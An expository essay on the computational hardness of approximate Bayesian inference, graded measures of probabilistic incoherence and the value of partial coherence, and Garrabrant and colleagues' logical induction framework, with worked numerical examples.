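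Cooper's construction rules out fast algorithms with a guaranteed relative error, even when no variables have been observed. Such an algorithm's estimate would be zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so it would still reveal whether the formula can be satisfied.

A small absolute error is much easier to achieve when there is no evidence to condition on. A computer can draw a value for each variable from its table, parents first, and repeat this many times. The share of samples in which $h$ is true estimates $P(h)$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to be far from its expected value, 50,000 samples are enough to come within 0.01 of the truth with a probability of at least 95%, however large the network is.

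Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this advantage disappears when the computer has to take evidence into account. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below 1/2 for the conditional probability $P(h\mid e)$ in every network. An error of 1/2 is worthless, because always answering 0.5 achieves it. The theorem holds even for networks with a single evidence variable and at most three parents per variable. It also rules out guaranteeing a small relative error, since that would imply a small absolute error. Huggins reports that an algorithm allowed to use random numbers and fail occasionally could give such guarantees only if randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists also think unlikely.

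Adding a switch to the formula network shows why evidence makes such a difference. The switch is a fair coin toss. The evidence variable is true if the switch is on and the formula is true, or if the switch is off and $n+10$ extra coins all land heads. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the first case never happens, so given the evidence the switch is certainly off. If at least one does, the first case is at least $2^{10}$ times as probable as the second, so given the evidence the switch is on with probability above 0.999. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability would distinguish these situations and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

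### Why rare evidence causes trouble

In the switch example with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the evidence has a probability of about $2^{-101}$. Evidence that is much less rare also causes trouble, because a conditional probability is a ratio, and small errors in either term change the ratio a lot when both terms are tiny.

Suppose the probability that $H$ is true and some evidence $E$ occurs is 0.9 in a million, and the probability that $H$ is false and $E$ occurs is 0.1 in a million. The posterior probability of $H$ given $E$ is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. An approximation that overstates the second probability by one in a million gives 0.9/(0.9 + 1.1) = 0.45, which makes $H$ look slightly less likely than not. If the two joint probabilities were 0.45 and 0.05, the same error would change the posterior by less than two millionths.

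Simple sampling also becomes slow when the evidence is improbable. In *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012) describe a rejection sampling procedure called QUERY, which draws a sample from a model, keeps it if it agrees with the evidence, and otherwise tries again. If the model picks a whole number from 1 to 180 at random and the evidence is that 2, 3 and 5 all divide it, QUERY keeps only multiples of 30, or about one draw in 30. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, collecting 100 usable samples takes about 100 million draws, and the resulting estimate of a posterior of 0.9 still has a standard error of 0.03.

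Freer and colleagues intend QUERY as a definition of conditioning and don't expect anyone to run it on serious problems. In *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Roy explains that the probability of a data set usually shrinks exponentially as the number of data points grows. Twenty independent observations, each with probability 1/2, have a joint probability of about one in a million, and forty have a joint probability of about one in a trillion. More data ought to improve an agent's beliefs, but with QUERY each extra observation also makes those beliefs require more computation.

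More sophisticated samplers avoid some of this waste, but it can be hard to know how long to run them. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out that the usual formula for the number of samples requires the probability being estimated. If that probability is zero, the number is infinite, and deciding whether it is finite is NP-hard.

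### Does approximation cure intractability?

These theorems bear on a dispute in cognitive science. Bayesian models describe human performance well in many tasks, from vision to language, although the calculations they propose are often NP-hard. Defenders commonly reply that the brain only approximates these calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij objected in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, that intractable Bayesian calculations are in general intractable to approximate as well.

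Their main example is the most probable explanation, the combination of true and false hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding a combination whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 1%, is NP-hard for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

Changing the notion of closeness doesn't remove the difficulty. *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, by Kwisthout and van Rooij, distinguishes explanations that are almost as probable as the best one from those that resemble it and those that are likely to be the best. An explanation can closely resemble the best one and still be very improbable. Kwisthout's *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* adds a fourth notion,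 closeness in rank, and argues that approximation is intractable in general under all four.

Researchers who model the mind as a sampler, such as Nick Chater, Adam Sanborn, Edward Vul and their colleagues, can reasonably answer that people don't have to compute a posterior distribution to some guaranteed accuracy. They can use heuristics, draw a few samples or accept a satisfactory explanation, and Vul's group found that a few samples are enough for good decisions in certain situations. Taking few samples may be the rational policy for an agent that could use the time for something else, though finding the best policy for a limited agent can be intractable too.

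Kwisthout and van Rooij accept those findings but explain them differently. Suppose an agent chooses between two explanations by drawing samples and taking a majority vote. If each sample favors the better explanation with probability 0.9, five samples give the right answer about 99% of the time. If the probability is 0.501, the same reliability takes more than a million samples, and in some networks the margin over 1/2 shrinks exponentially as the network grows. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the difference in the number of samples needed comes entirely from the problem. A good result with five samples is evidence that this problem had a large margin, but it is little evidence of how well sampling works on problems with small margins.

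They therefore ask anyone who claims that approximation makes a model tractable to define the kind of approximation. If that kind is NP-hard in general, the claimant should also name the restrictions that hold in real situations, prove that these restrictions make the approximation tractable, and give some evidence that real situations satisfy them. This is a demanding standard for a psychologist, but calling an agent "approximately Bayesian" guarantees nothing unless the standard is met.

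### Restrictions that make inference tractable

Parameterized complexity theory is a way to find such restrictions. Its central idea is that an algorithm's running time may grow very quickly with one feature of a problem but only polynomially with the problem's overall size. If that feature stays small, even very large problems are tractable.

The most important feature for exact inference is treewidth, which measures how far a network's connections depart from a tree. It tends to be low when connections are local. For finding the most probable explanation, Kwisthout and van Rooij give a running time of order $c^{w}n$, where $c$ is the largest number of values a variable can take, $w$ is the treewidth and $n$ is the number of variables. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables, $c^{w}n$ is 32,000 at a treewidth of 5 and about $10^{18}$ at a treewidth of 50. An agent limited to networks of low treewidth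 loses no accuracy on them, but it can't handle every possible network.

The difficulty of approximate inference depends on different features. Kwisthout collects the known results and adds several new ones. Two of the features measure how strongly variables depend on their parents. Each variable has a factor, which is the most that a change in its parents can multiply the probability of one of its values. If an illness raises the probability of a symptom from 0.2 to 0.4, the symptom's factor is 2. The local variance bound is the largest factor in the network. The dependence value is the product of all the variables' factors, given the evidence. A network with thirty such symptoms, all with unobserved causes, has a local variance bound of 2 but a dependence value of more than a billion.

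The table gives the main results for estimating a conditional probability to within an absolute error. A "limited" feature stays within a fixed bound as the network grows, and a limited error doesn't have to shrink.

| What is limited | Tractable to approximate? |
|---|---|
| the error | no |
| the error, the number of parents and the number of evidence variables | no |
| the error and the rarity of the evidence | yes, by rejection sampling |
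| the dependence value alone | no |
| the error and the dependence value | yes |
| the error, the local variance bound and the number of evidence variables | yes |

Kwisthout also lists a posterior probability that is not too small, combined with a limited error, as sufficient for tractable approximation. However, the underlying theorem counts only samples from the posterior distribution and omits the computation needed to produce them, which is the difficult part when evidence is rare.

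The entry for the dependence value comes from Dagum and Chavez, whose algorithm takes polynomial time whenever the dependence value grows no faster than a polynomial. Exact inference on the same networks remains NP-hard, even if the dependence value never rises more than slightly above 1. Approximation therefore reduces the computation needed here, which is why Kwisthout and van Rooij call it "neither panacea nor placebo".

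The last row of the table shows that rare evidence is not always a problem. Suppose a sampler fixes the evidence variables at their observed values, draws all the others, and weights each sample by how probable it makes the evidence. With a local variance bound of 2 and five evidence variables, no sample can have more than $2^5=32$ times the weight of another, so a moderate number of samples gives a reliable average even if the evidence is a one-in-a-million event. With 30 evidence variables, the ratio can exceed a billion, and the answer may depend on a few samples that the computer will probably never draw.

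Inference is hardest in networks with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Dagum and Luby (1997) state their hardness result in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* for networks that may contain such values. Huggins concludes that determinism is the real obstacle, because variables that behave like logical connectives let a network encode a formula. The programs in Solomonoff's mixture are an extreme case, since each either prints the observed data or doesn't.

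When quantities are continuous, determinism can make inference impossible as well as slow. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed a pair of variables that a computer can sample perfectly but whose conditional probabilities no algorithm can compute. Roy says in the MIRI interview that adding sufficiently smooth, independent noise to a variable can make conditioning computable again.

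### Worst cases and typical cases

Kwisthout and Cassio de Campos stress in their tutorial *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (2015) that NP-hardness means, "no more, no less", that we cannot hope for a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance. Assuming P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some networks, but the theorem doesn't establish how common those networks are or whether they arise in practice. A medical network is unlikely to encode a satisfiability problem, and its probabilities may be far enough from 0 and 1 for sampling to work well.

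The gap between worst and typical cases doesn't show that typical cases are easy. Many successful Bayesian models of cognition describe small laboratory tasks, and a method that works with ten variables may be impractical with a thousand. To draw conclusions about everyday reasoning, we need to know which restrictions everyday problems satisfy. Kwisthout and van Rooij suggest that human belief networks may have low treewidth, because this prevents a learner from fitting noise in its data and people seem to avoid that mistake. The argument is plausible but indirect, because it doesn't rest on measurements of the treewidth of anyone's beliefs. Their approach is still testable, since it predicts that people will reason quickly and well where the restrictions hold and worse where they don't.

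An agent may also be unable to tell in advance which of its problems are easy enough for the polynomial-time guarantee to apply. Kwisthout notes that calculating the dependence value normally requires the posterior probabilities the agent is trying to approximate.

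## Degrees of coherence: whether coming closer to the ideal makes an agent better

An agent that approximates each probability separately can end up with degrees of belief that contradict one another. It might give influenza a probability of 0.65 and the absence of influenza 0.4. An agent is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which require these two numbers to add up to one. The laws also require certainty about every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, and an agent with limited computation can at best approach this certainty in the limit. Real agents are therefore always somewhat incoherent. If coherence is an ideal worth approximating, an agent should benefit from becoming less incoherent, even if it never becomes fully coherent.

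### Measuring incoherence by sure losses

The best-known argument for coherence comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who built on work by Frank Ramsey. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if $A$ is true and nothing otherwise. An agent whose degree of belief in $A$ is 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price and will buy or sell the ticket for that amount. If its degree of belief in not-$A$ is also 0.6, it will pay $1.20 for this ticket and a second one that pays $1 if $A$ is false. Exactly one of them pays $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that each seem fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book against an agent exists if and only if its degrees of belief are incoherent.

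This result only sorts agents into coherent and incoherent ones. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, turned it into a scale. The size of the guaranteed loss is not enough on its own, because doubling every bet doubles the loss without changing the agent's beliefs. They therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets and look for the combination of bets that makes this ratio largest. One version of their measure is

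$$\max_{\alpha}\;\min_{s}\;\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,(p_i-X_i(s))}{\sum_i|\alpha_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the agent's price for ticket $i$, $X_i(s)$ is what that ticket pays in state $s$, and $\alpha_i$ is the number of tickets the agent buys (or sells, if $\alpha_i$ is negative). For the agent with prices of 0.6 and 0.6, the worst combination is equal numbers of both tickets, and its rate of incoherence is 0.20/2 = 0.1. Dividing by the largest single stake instead of the total gives 0.2.

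The choice of denominator can change how agents compare. Suppose one agent pays $1.01 for a ticket that is certain to pay $1, and another pays $6 for it. Dividing each agent's sure loss by the $1 stake gives rates of 0.01 and 5. Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing by the most the agent could lose, which is the deposit a cautious betting partner would demand. Both agents are certain to lose their whole deposit, so both have a rate of 1, and an agent that lowered its price from $6 to $1.01 would not improve its rate.

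The same method can measure the incoherence of a statistical practice. Many researchers reject a hypothesis whenever a test reaches the 5% significance level, however precise their data are. Schervish and colleagues consider a measurement with normally distributed error and two hypotheses, that the true value is 0 and that it is 1. The 5% rule leads to the same choices as a prior probability for the value 0 of 0.76 when the standard deviation is 1, and of 0.67 when it is 2. An instrument's precision is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so a researcher who follows the rule in both cases acts on two different probabilities for the same hypothesis. Someone who trades against the researcher can use this difference to impose a guaranteed loss of up to about 8% of the researcher's deposit.

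### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that partial progress towards an ideal can be a mistake. If one of the conditions for the best possible outcome cannot hold, satisfying all the others is often not the best choice.

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, illustrates the theorem with someone whose welfare from $a$ apples, $b$ bananas and $c$ cherries is $ab+bc+ca$, and whose supplies must satisfy $a+b^2c^2+(b^2+c^2)/4=1$. The best choice is 0.577 apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, which gives a welfare of about 1.218. Suppose a restriction that works like a tax makes an extra apple worth twice as much, relative to an extra cherry, as the ideal requires. If the person still has equal amounts of bananas and cherries, as in the ideal, their welfare is about 1.097. They can reach 1.108 with 0.626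 bananas and 0.946 cherries.

The theorem applies when the quantities are not separable, meaning that the best amount of one depends on the amounts of the others. Its conclusion is also narrower than people often assume. The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* points out that the theorem concerns the rates at which quantities trade off, and that it does not apply to one kind of approximation. If several goods contribute independently to total value, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal in terms of those goods.

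The laws of probability tie degrees of belief together, so correcting them one at a time can cause a similar problem. Suppose $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, and the evidence supports probabilities of 0.3 for $A$, 0.3 for $B$ and 0.6 for "$A$ or $B$". An agent's degrees of belief are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 respectively. These are coherent, but the agent is too confident in $A$ and not confident enough in $B$. It then notices its mistake about $A$ and lowers its degree of belief in $A$ to 0.3 without changing the others.

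Two of the three numbers now match the evidence, but 0.3 and 0.1 do not add up to 0.6. The agent will buy a ticket on "$A$ or $B$" for 60 cents and sell tickets on $A$ and $B$ for 30 and 10 cents. If $A$ or $B$ turns out true, it collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither does, no ticket pays out. The agent loses 20 cents either way. Before the correction, nobody could have guaranteed that loss.

The correction still made the agent's beliefs more accurate in expectation. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). If the probabilities supported by the evidence are right, the agent's expected score is higher than if it held those probabilities, by the sum of the squared differences between them and its degrees of belief.

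| Beliefs in $A$, $B$ and "$A$ or $B$" | Sure loss on $1 tickets | Extra expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 (original) | none | 0.08 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 (only $A$ corrected) | 20 cents | 0.04 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 (best coherent beliefs with $B$ at 0.1) | none | 0.06 |
| 0.367, 0.167, 0.533 (coherent beliefs nearest to the second row) | none | 0.027 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 (supported by the evidence) | none | 0 |

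The third row shows the second-best pattern. If the agent cannot change its belief in $B$ but insists on coherence, its most accurate option is to move both other beliefs away from the values the evidence supports. If it cares only about expected accuracy, it does better to remain incoherent.

### Which steps guarantee an improvement

De Bona and Staffel (2017) showed in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of becoming less incoherent make an agent more accurate, whatever turns out to be true. The main one is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent beliefs. For an agent with beliefs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, these are the beliefs in the fourth row of the table, which spread the gap of 0.2 equally over the three numbers. Moving there lowers the agent's Brier score from 0.660 to 0.647 if $A$ is true, from 1.060 to 1.047 if $B$ is true, and from 0.460 to 0.447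 if neither is. Stopping partway also lowers the score in all three cases, so the agent benefits even without reaching full coherence.

The guarantee requires the accuracy measure to be strictly proper, so that a coherent agent always expects its own degrees of belief to score better than any others. De Bona and Staffel's result also requires convexity, which means that the penalty for a belief halfway between two others is never more than the average of their penalties. The distance that defines "nearest" has to match the accuracy measure, so for the Brier score it is ordinary squared distance. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel argues that suitable steps toward coherence make an agent's beliefs more accurate and less vulnerable to Dutch books at the same time, which gives imperfect agents a reason to care about an ideal they will never reach.

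The result does not cover every reduction in incoherence. The agent could also become coherent by returning to its original 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, but if $B$ is true this raises its Brier score from 1.06 to 1.22. Giacomo Molinari asked whether less incoherence is better even when the step does not guarantee greater accuracy. He proved that De Bona and Staffel's measure of incoherence equals the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy that an agent misses by keeping its current beliefs. In the example this gain is about 0.013, the amount by which the score falls in all three cases. Someone who values only accuracy should therefore think that less incoherence is always better if and only if they think that missing less guaranteed accuracy is always better. Molinari leaves open whether it is. The example suggests that missed guaranteed accuracy is at most one consideration among several, since the original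 beliefs miss none but have twice the expected penalty of the incoherent ones.

The case that greater coherence improves action is weaker. Konek objects in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that an agent can become less vulnerable to Dutch books while making worse decisions. In one example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his degrees of belief are 0.2 for heads and 0.2 for tails. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them reduces his rate of incoherence from 0.3 to zero and improves his accuracy however the coin lands.

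Now he has to choose between a safe option, which gives 3 units of utility on heads and 4 on tails, and a risky one, which gives −1 on heads and 6 on tails. If he uses his original belief in heads, he takes the risky option, whose expected utility is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6. Once his belief in heads rises above 1/3, he takes the safe option, whose expected utility is only 3.8. He would have done better to keep his belief in heads and raise his belief in tails to 0.8. Even acting on the slightly incoherent beliefs 0.2 and 0.794 has at least as high an expected utility as acting on 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depend on the coin.

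Joshua has information that De Bona and Staffel's argument leaves out, so this does not refute them. An agent that knows nothing about the coin can rely only on improvements that are certain, so it is reasonable for it to move towards 0.5 and 0.5. Konek also offers a repair, which measures the practical value of beliefs by how much utility the agent gives up, on average, across the decisions it may face. If this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value. This condition can fail. For beliefs of 0.9 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation, no step is certain to improve both the logarithmic and spherical scores, two standard strictly proper measures. Konek doesn't fully defend the condition.

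Carr defends the study of ideal rationality in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, but also warns that moving closer to the ideal may not always be better. On her account, people ought to do whatever ranks highest among the possibilities their circumstances leave open. A borrower ought to return her library books by six o'clock. If it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay a fine. The ranking is the same in both cases, but her best remaining option includes a fine, which is not part of the ideal.

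### Which agents count as approximately rational

All these results assume that we know an agent's degrees of belief and that they are close enough to coherence for the comparison to be useful. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, doubts that successful Bayesian models of the mind establish this. His main example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. Psychologists model this as Bayesian inference, but they assume that people run only a few mental simulations, perhaps three to seven. People in such experiments sometimes give a higher probability to a detailed outcome, such as the tower falling and its red bricks ending up ahead of its blue ones, than to the tower falling at all.

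No coherent agent can make that judgment. Defenders of the model suggest that people save effort by simulating only some of the bricks. Levy replies that this may explain the error but doesn't make it rational. He adds that approximations of Bayesian inference generally fail to meet the conditions of the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, so their users can't claim those guarantees.

An agent's coherence can depend heavily on how it samples. Suppose an event has probability 1/2, and an agent estimates the probability of the event from five samples and the probability of its absence from another five. The two estimates add up to one only about 25% of the time, and the average sure loss on a pair of $1 tickets is about 25 cents. With 100 samples for each estimate, exact coherence is even rarer, at about 6%, but the average sure loss falls to about 6 cents. If the agent instead uses the same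 five samples for both estimates, it is always coherent, because the proportions in a single set of samples obey the laws of probability. Levy is right that the sampler lacks the ideal's guarantees, but reusing samples makes these estimates coherent without extra samples, although each remains as inaccurate as before.

It can also be unclear which part of an agent to compare with the ideal. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. When the diner notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which they like less than Xi'an noodles, they switch to the Xi'an noodles. An ideally rational agent's preference between two options doesn't reverse when a third option becomes available. Two models with identical mathematics can account for the switch:

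- The diner has fixed, consistent preferences but can consult them only through noisy samples. The comparison with Lanzhou noodles is a hint that Xi'an noodles are good. The preferences are rational, but the diner's choices do not always match them.
- The diner's preferences are simply tendencies to produce certain samples. The choices always express the preferences, but the preferences lack the consistency of the ideal.

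Both models predict the same choices in every situation, so no experiment on choices can decide between them. Aronowitz argues that this problem affects almost every theory of approximate rationality. Brain scans would not easily solve it, because the ideal theory doesn't specify what form a preference takes inside an agent. Simplicity and similar considerations may favor the model with fixed preferences for very consistent agents and the other model for very erratic ones, but they help little with agents in between.

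The same question arises for the agent that took two sets of five samples. It is incoherent if its degrees of belief are the estimates it gives, and coherent if they are the probabilities it samples from. Anyone who tests a person or a language model for coherence has to choose between such descriptions. Under either description, if the agent bets on its estimates, a betting partner who sees both prices can take 25 cents from it on average.

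### When free information becomes harmful

Bayes' rule assumes that the agent starts out coherent, so it doesn't specify how an incoherent agent should learn. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends an argument about bets made before and after learning to plans for updating incoherent beliefs. But even a coherent agent may doubt that it will update correctly, and this doubt is enough for it to lose one of the ideal's most attractive guarantees.

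In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. If $E[u(a)\mid e]$ is the expected utility of action $a$ after evidence $e$, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,E[u(a)\mid e]$$

The left side is the value of looking at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The inequality holds because the agent can still make its original choice after seeing the evidence, and will switch only if another action now looks better.

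The proof assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth showed that without this certainty, maximizing expected utility can require an agent to refuse free and relevant information.

For example, suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and can accept a bet that wins 1 unit of utility if the hypothesis is true and loses 1 if it is false. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Before deciding, the agent can look at the result of a free test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so an agent that updates correctly still accepts, and looking at the result neither helps nor harms it.

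Now suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that it will ignore its prior and start from even odds. This is base-rate neglect, which Levy lists among the fallacies that approximate Bayesian reasoning can produce. After a negative result, the agent would then give the hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and decline a bet that is still favorable. Accepting only after a positive result is worth 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, so the expected utility of looking is $0.8-0.1q$. The agent should therefore refuse to look for any $q$ above zero.

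The same error can be harmless in a slightly different case. If the prior is 0.7, a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.37, so an agent that updates correctly declines the bet, as does an agent that ignores its prior. Looking at the test then raises expected utility from 0.4 to 0.5 for both agents.

A weaker guarantee still holds in the case where looking does harm. If the chance of a faulty update is $q$ regardless of the facts, looking can lower expected utility by at most $q$ times the difference between the value of choosing without the information and the worst possible outcome. With a prior of 0.9, that difference is 1.8, so an agent with a 1% chance of a faulty update has an expected loss of at most 0.018. Its actual expected loss is 0.001.

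## Uncertainty about mathematics: guarantees designed for limited computation

An agent can have all the evidence it needs and still be incoherent because it hasn't finished a calculation. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/10 to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. The definition of π settles the digit, so the claim is either provable or refutable, and a coherent agent must give it a probability of 1 or 0. Coherence thus requires certainty about every theorem, which philosophers call logical omniscience. No computer can meet this requirement, because no program can tell for every sentence of arithmetic whether it has a proof.

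*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement to a single law of probability: if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, the agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Bayes' rule doesn't tell the agent how to revise its probabilities after thinking, because the rule revises them in response to new data.

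The Dutch book argument has the same flaw. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 can pay the agent 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is 7, and is certain to make 90 cents. By de Finetti's standard, anyone who knows less mathematics than their bookmaker is irrational. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells asked for a weaker standard, and Garrabrant and his co-authors provide one by limiting the bookmaker's computation as well as the agent's.

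### A market in sentences

Their agent publishes prices every day. Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that works like de Finetti's $1 ticket. The share's price in dollars is the agent's probability for the sentence, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. A theorem prover slowly adds to a public list of proved sentences. On day $n$, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

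The bookmakers are programs called traders. On day $n$, a trader has time polynomial in $n$ to decide how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its orders may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price causes at most a tiny change in an order. This rule deals with sentences such as "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance their orders. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

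Many shares never pay out, because arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided. The theory therefore values a trader's holdings in every plausible world, meaning every way of labeling the sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten shares of $B$ at 30 cents. Once the prover lists "$A$ or $B$", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if neither $A$ nor $B$ is ever proved.

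A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. A trader exploits a market if the trader's net worth has a lower limit across all days and plausible worlds but no upper limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the criterion as the requirement that no polynomial-time trading strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits over time. The market may lose money to such a strategy, but only a finite amount in total.

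### Buying at 0.3 and selling at 0.7

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Suppose that its price swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. A trader can buy one share whenever the price falls to 0.3 and sell it when the price next reaches 0.7.

| After | Cash | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first purchase | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | $0.70 |
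| the first sale | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| the second purchase | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1.10 |
| the second sale | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| the hundredth sale | $40.00 | $40.00 | $40.00 |

The trader is never more than 30 cents behind, and if the swings never stopped, its profit would grow without limit. The swings in a logical inductor must therefore stop eventually. The strategy uses no facts about prime numbers, and it works for any two thresholds. A price that never settled would cross some pair of thresholds infinitely often, so the price of every sentence must converge.

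The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues needs two refinements to the trader's strategy. Buying a whole share at 0.3 and nothing at 0.31 is not continuous, so the trader starts buying fractions of a share just below 0.4 and buys the rest if the price falls to 0.3. It sells gradually between 0.6 and 0.7, so every full swing earns at least 20 cents. The trader must also never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares in the first swing, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, it would profit from each swing, but its possible loss would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

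### How to set prices that no trader can exploit

Their construction shows that a computer can produce such a market. It has four steps:

1. List every efficient trader. A computer can do this by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and ignoring any program that exceeds its limit or returns an invalid order.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The computer scales down a copy's orders whenever they could otherwise make it lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
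3. Combine the copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The copy of trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gets weight $2^{-k-b}$, and on day $n$ only the first $n$ traders take part.
4. Set the prices for day $n$ so that the firm's trades that day gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

The firm's total gain is less than $1, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, so the firm cannot exploit the market. If any single efficient trader could exploit it, the firm could too, because the weighted losses of all the other copies add up to at most $2. Therefore no efficient trader can exploit the market.

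The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous function from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. The function here adds the firm's order for each sentence to that sentence's price, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. With a single sentence at price $p$ and an order for $2(0.6-p)$ shares, a price of 0.5 moves to 0.7, while 0.6 stays the same. At an unchanged point, for each sentence, the firm either orders nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The computer tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to such a point.

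### Which ideal properties return

Prices become coherent in the limit, because otherwise a trader could exploit them. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 10 cents a day by buying one share every day. If prices settled at incoherent values, such as the 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in the earlier example, a trader could make a sure profit of 20 cents every day. Garrabrant and his co-authors also prove that the limiting prices dominate the Solomonoff prior. This does not contradict Putnam's argument, because no program can compute the limiting prices. The sentences with a limiting price of 1 are exactly the theorems, so a program that could recognize when a limiting price is 1 could also decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

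Certainty in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself, since a program could achieve it by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing this to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor also learns patterns long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic has no general proof of this. For each input $n$, let $s_n$ be the sentence that the output on $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program proves $s_n$, but the proof may not arrive until day $2^n$. The price of $s_n$ on day $n$ nevertheless converges to 1. If it kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. The wait between trades may be enormous, but the criterion allows a trader to wait any length of time.

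This works for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare the process to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without proofs. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one.

When there is no pattern that traders can find in time, the prices converge to frequencies. For example, if certain digits of π are so far out that no trader can predict them better than chance in the time it has, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, until the prover settles the question. The prices are also calibrated in a limited sense. If the prices of sentences in such a sequence stay near 80 cents, and the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The share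 need not converge if the sentences come in ever longer blocks that are all true or all false.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later beliefs. On day $n$, its price for a sentence is close to the price it expects the sentence to have on day $2^n$, and the gap shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Roughly, it also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p$$

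This means that if it supposes it will later give $\varphi$ a probability above 0.95, its present probability for $\varphi$ on that supposition is at least about 0.95. Unlike Neth's agent, an agent with such trust would not refuse a free test for fear of misreading the result. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold, because a sharp one would make it fail for a sentence that is true exactly when its own later probability is below 0.5.

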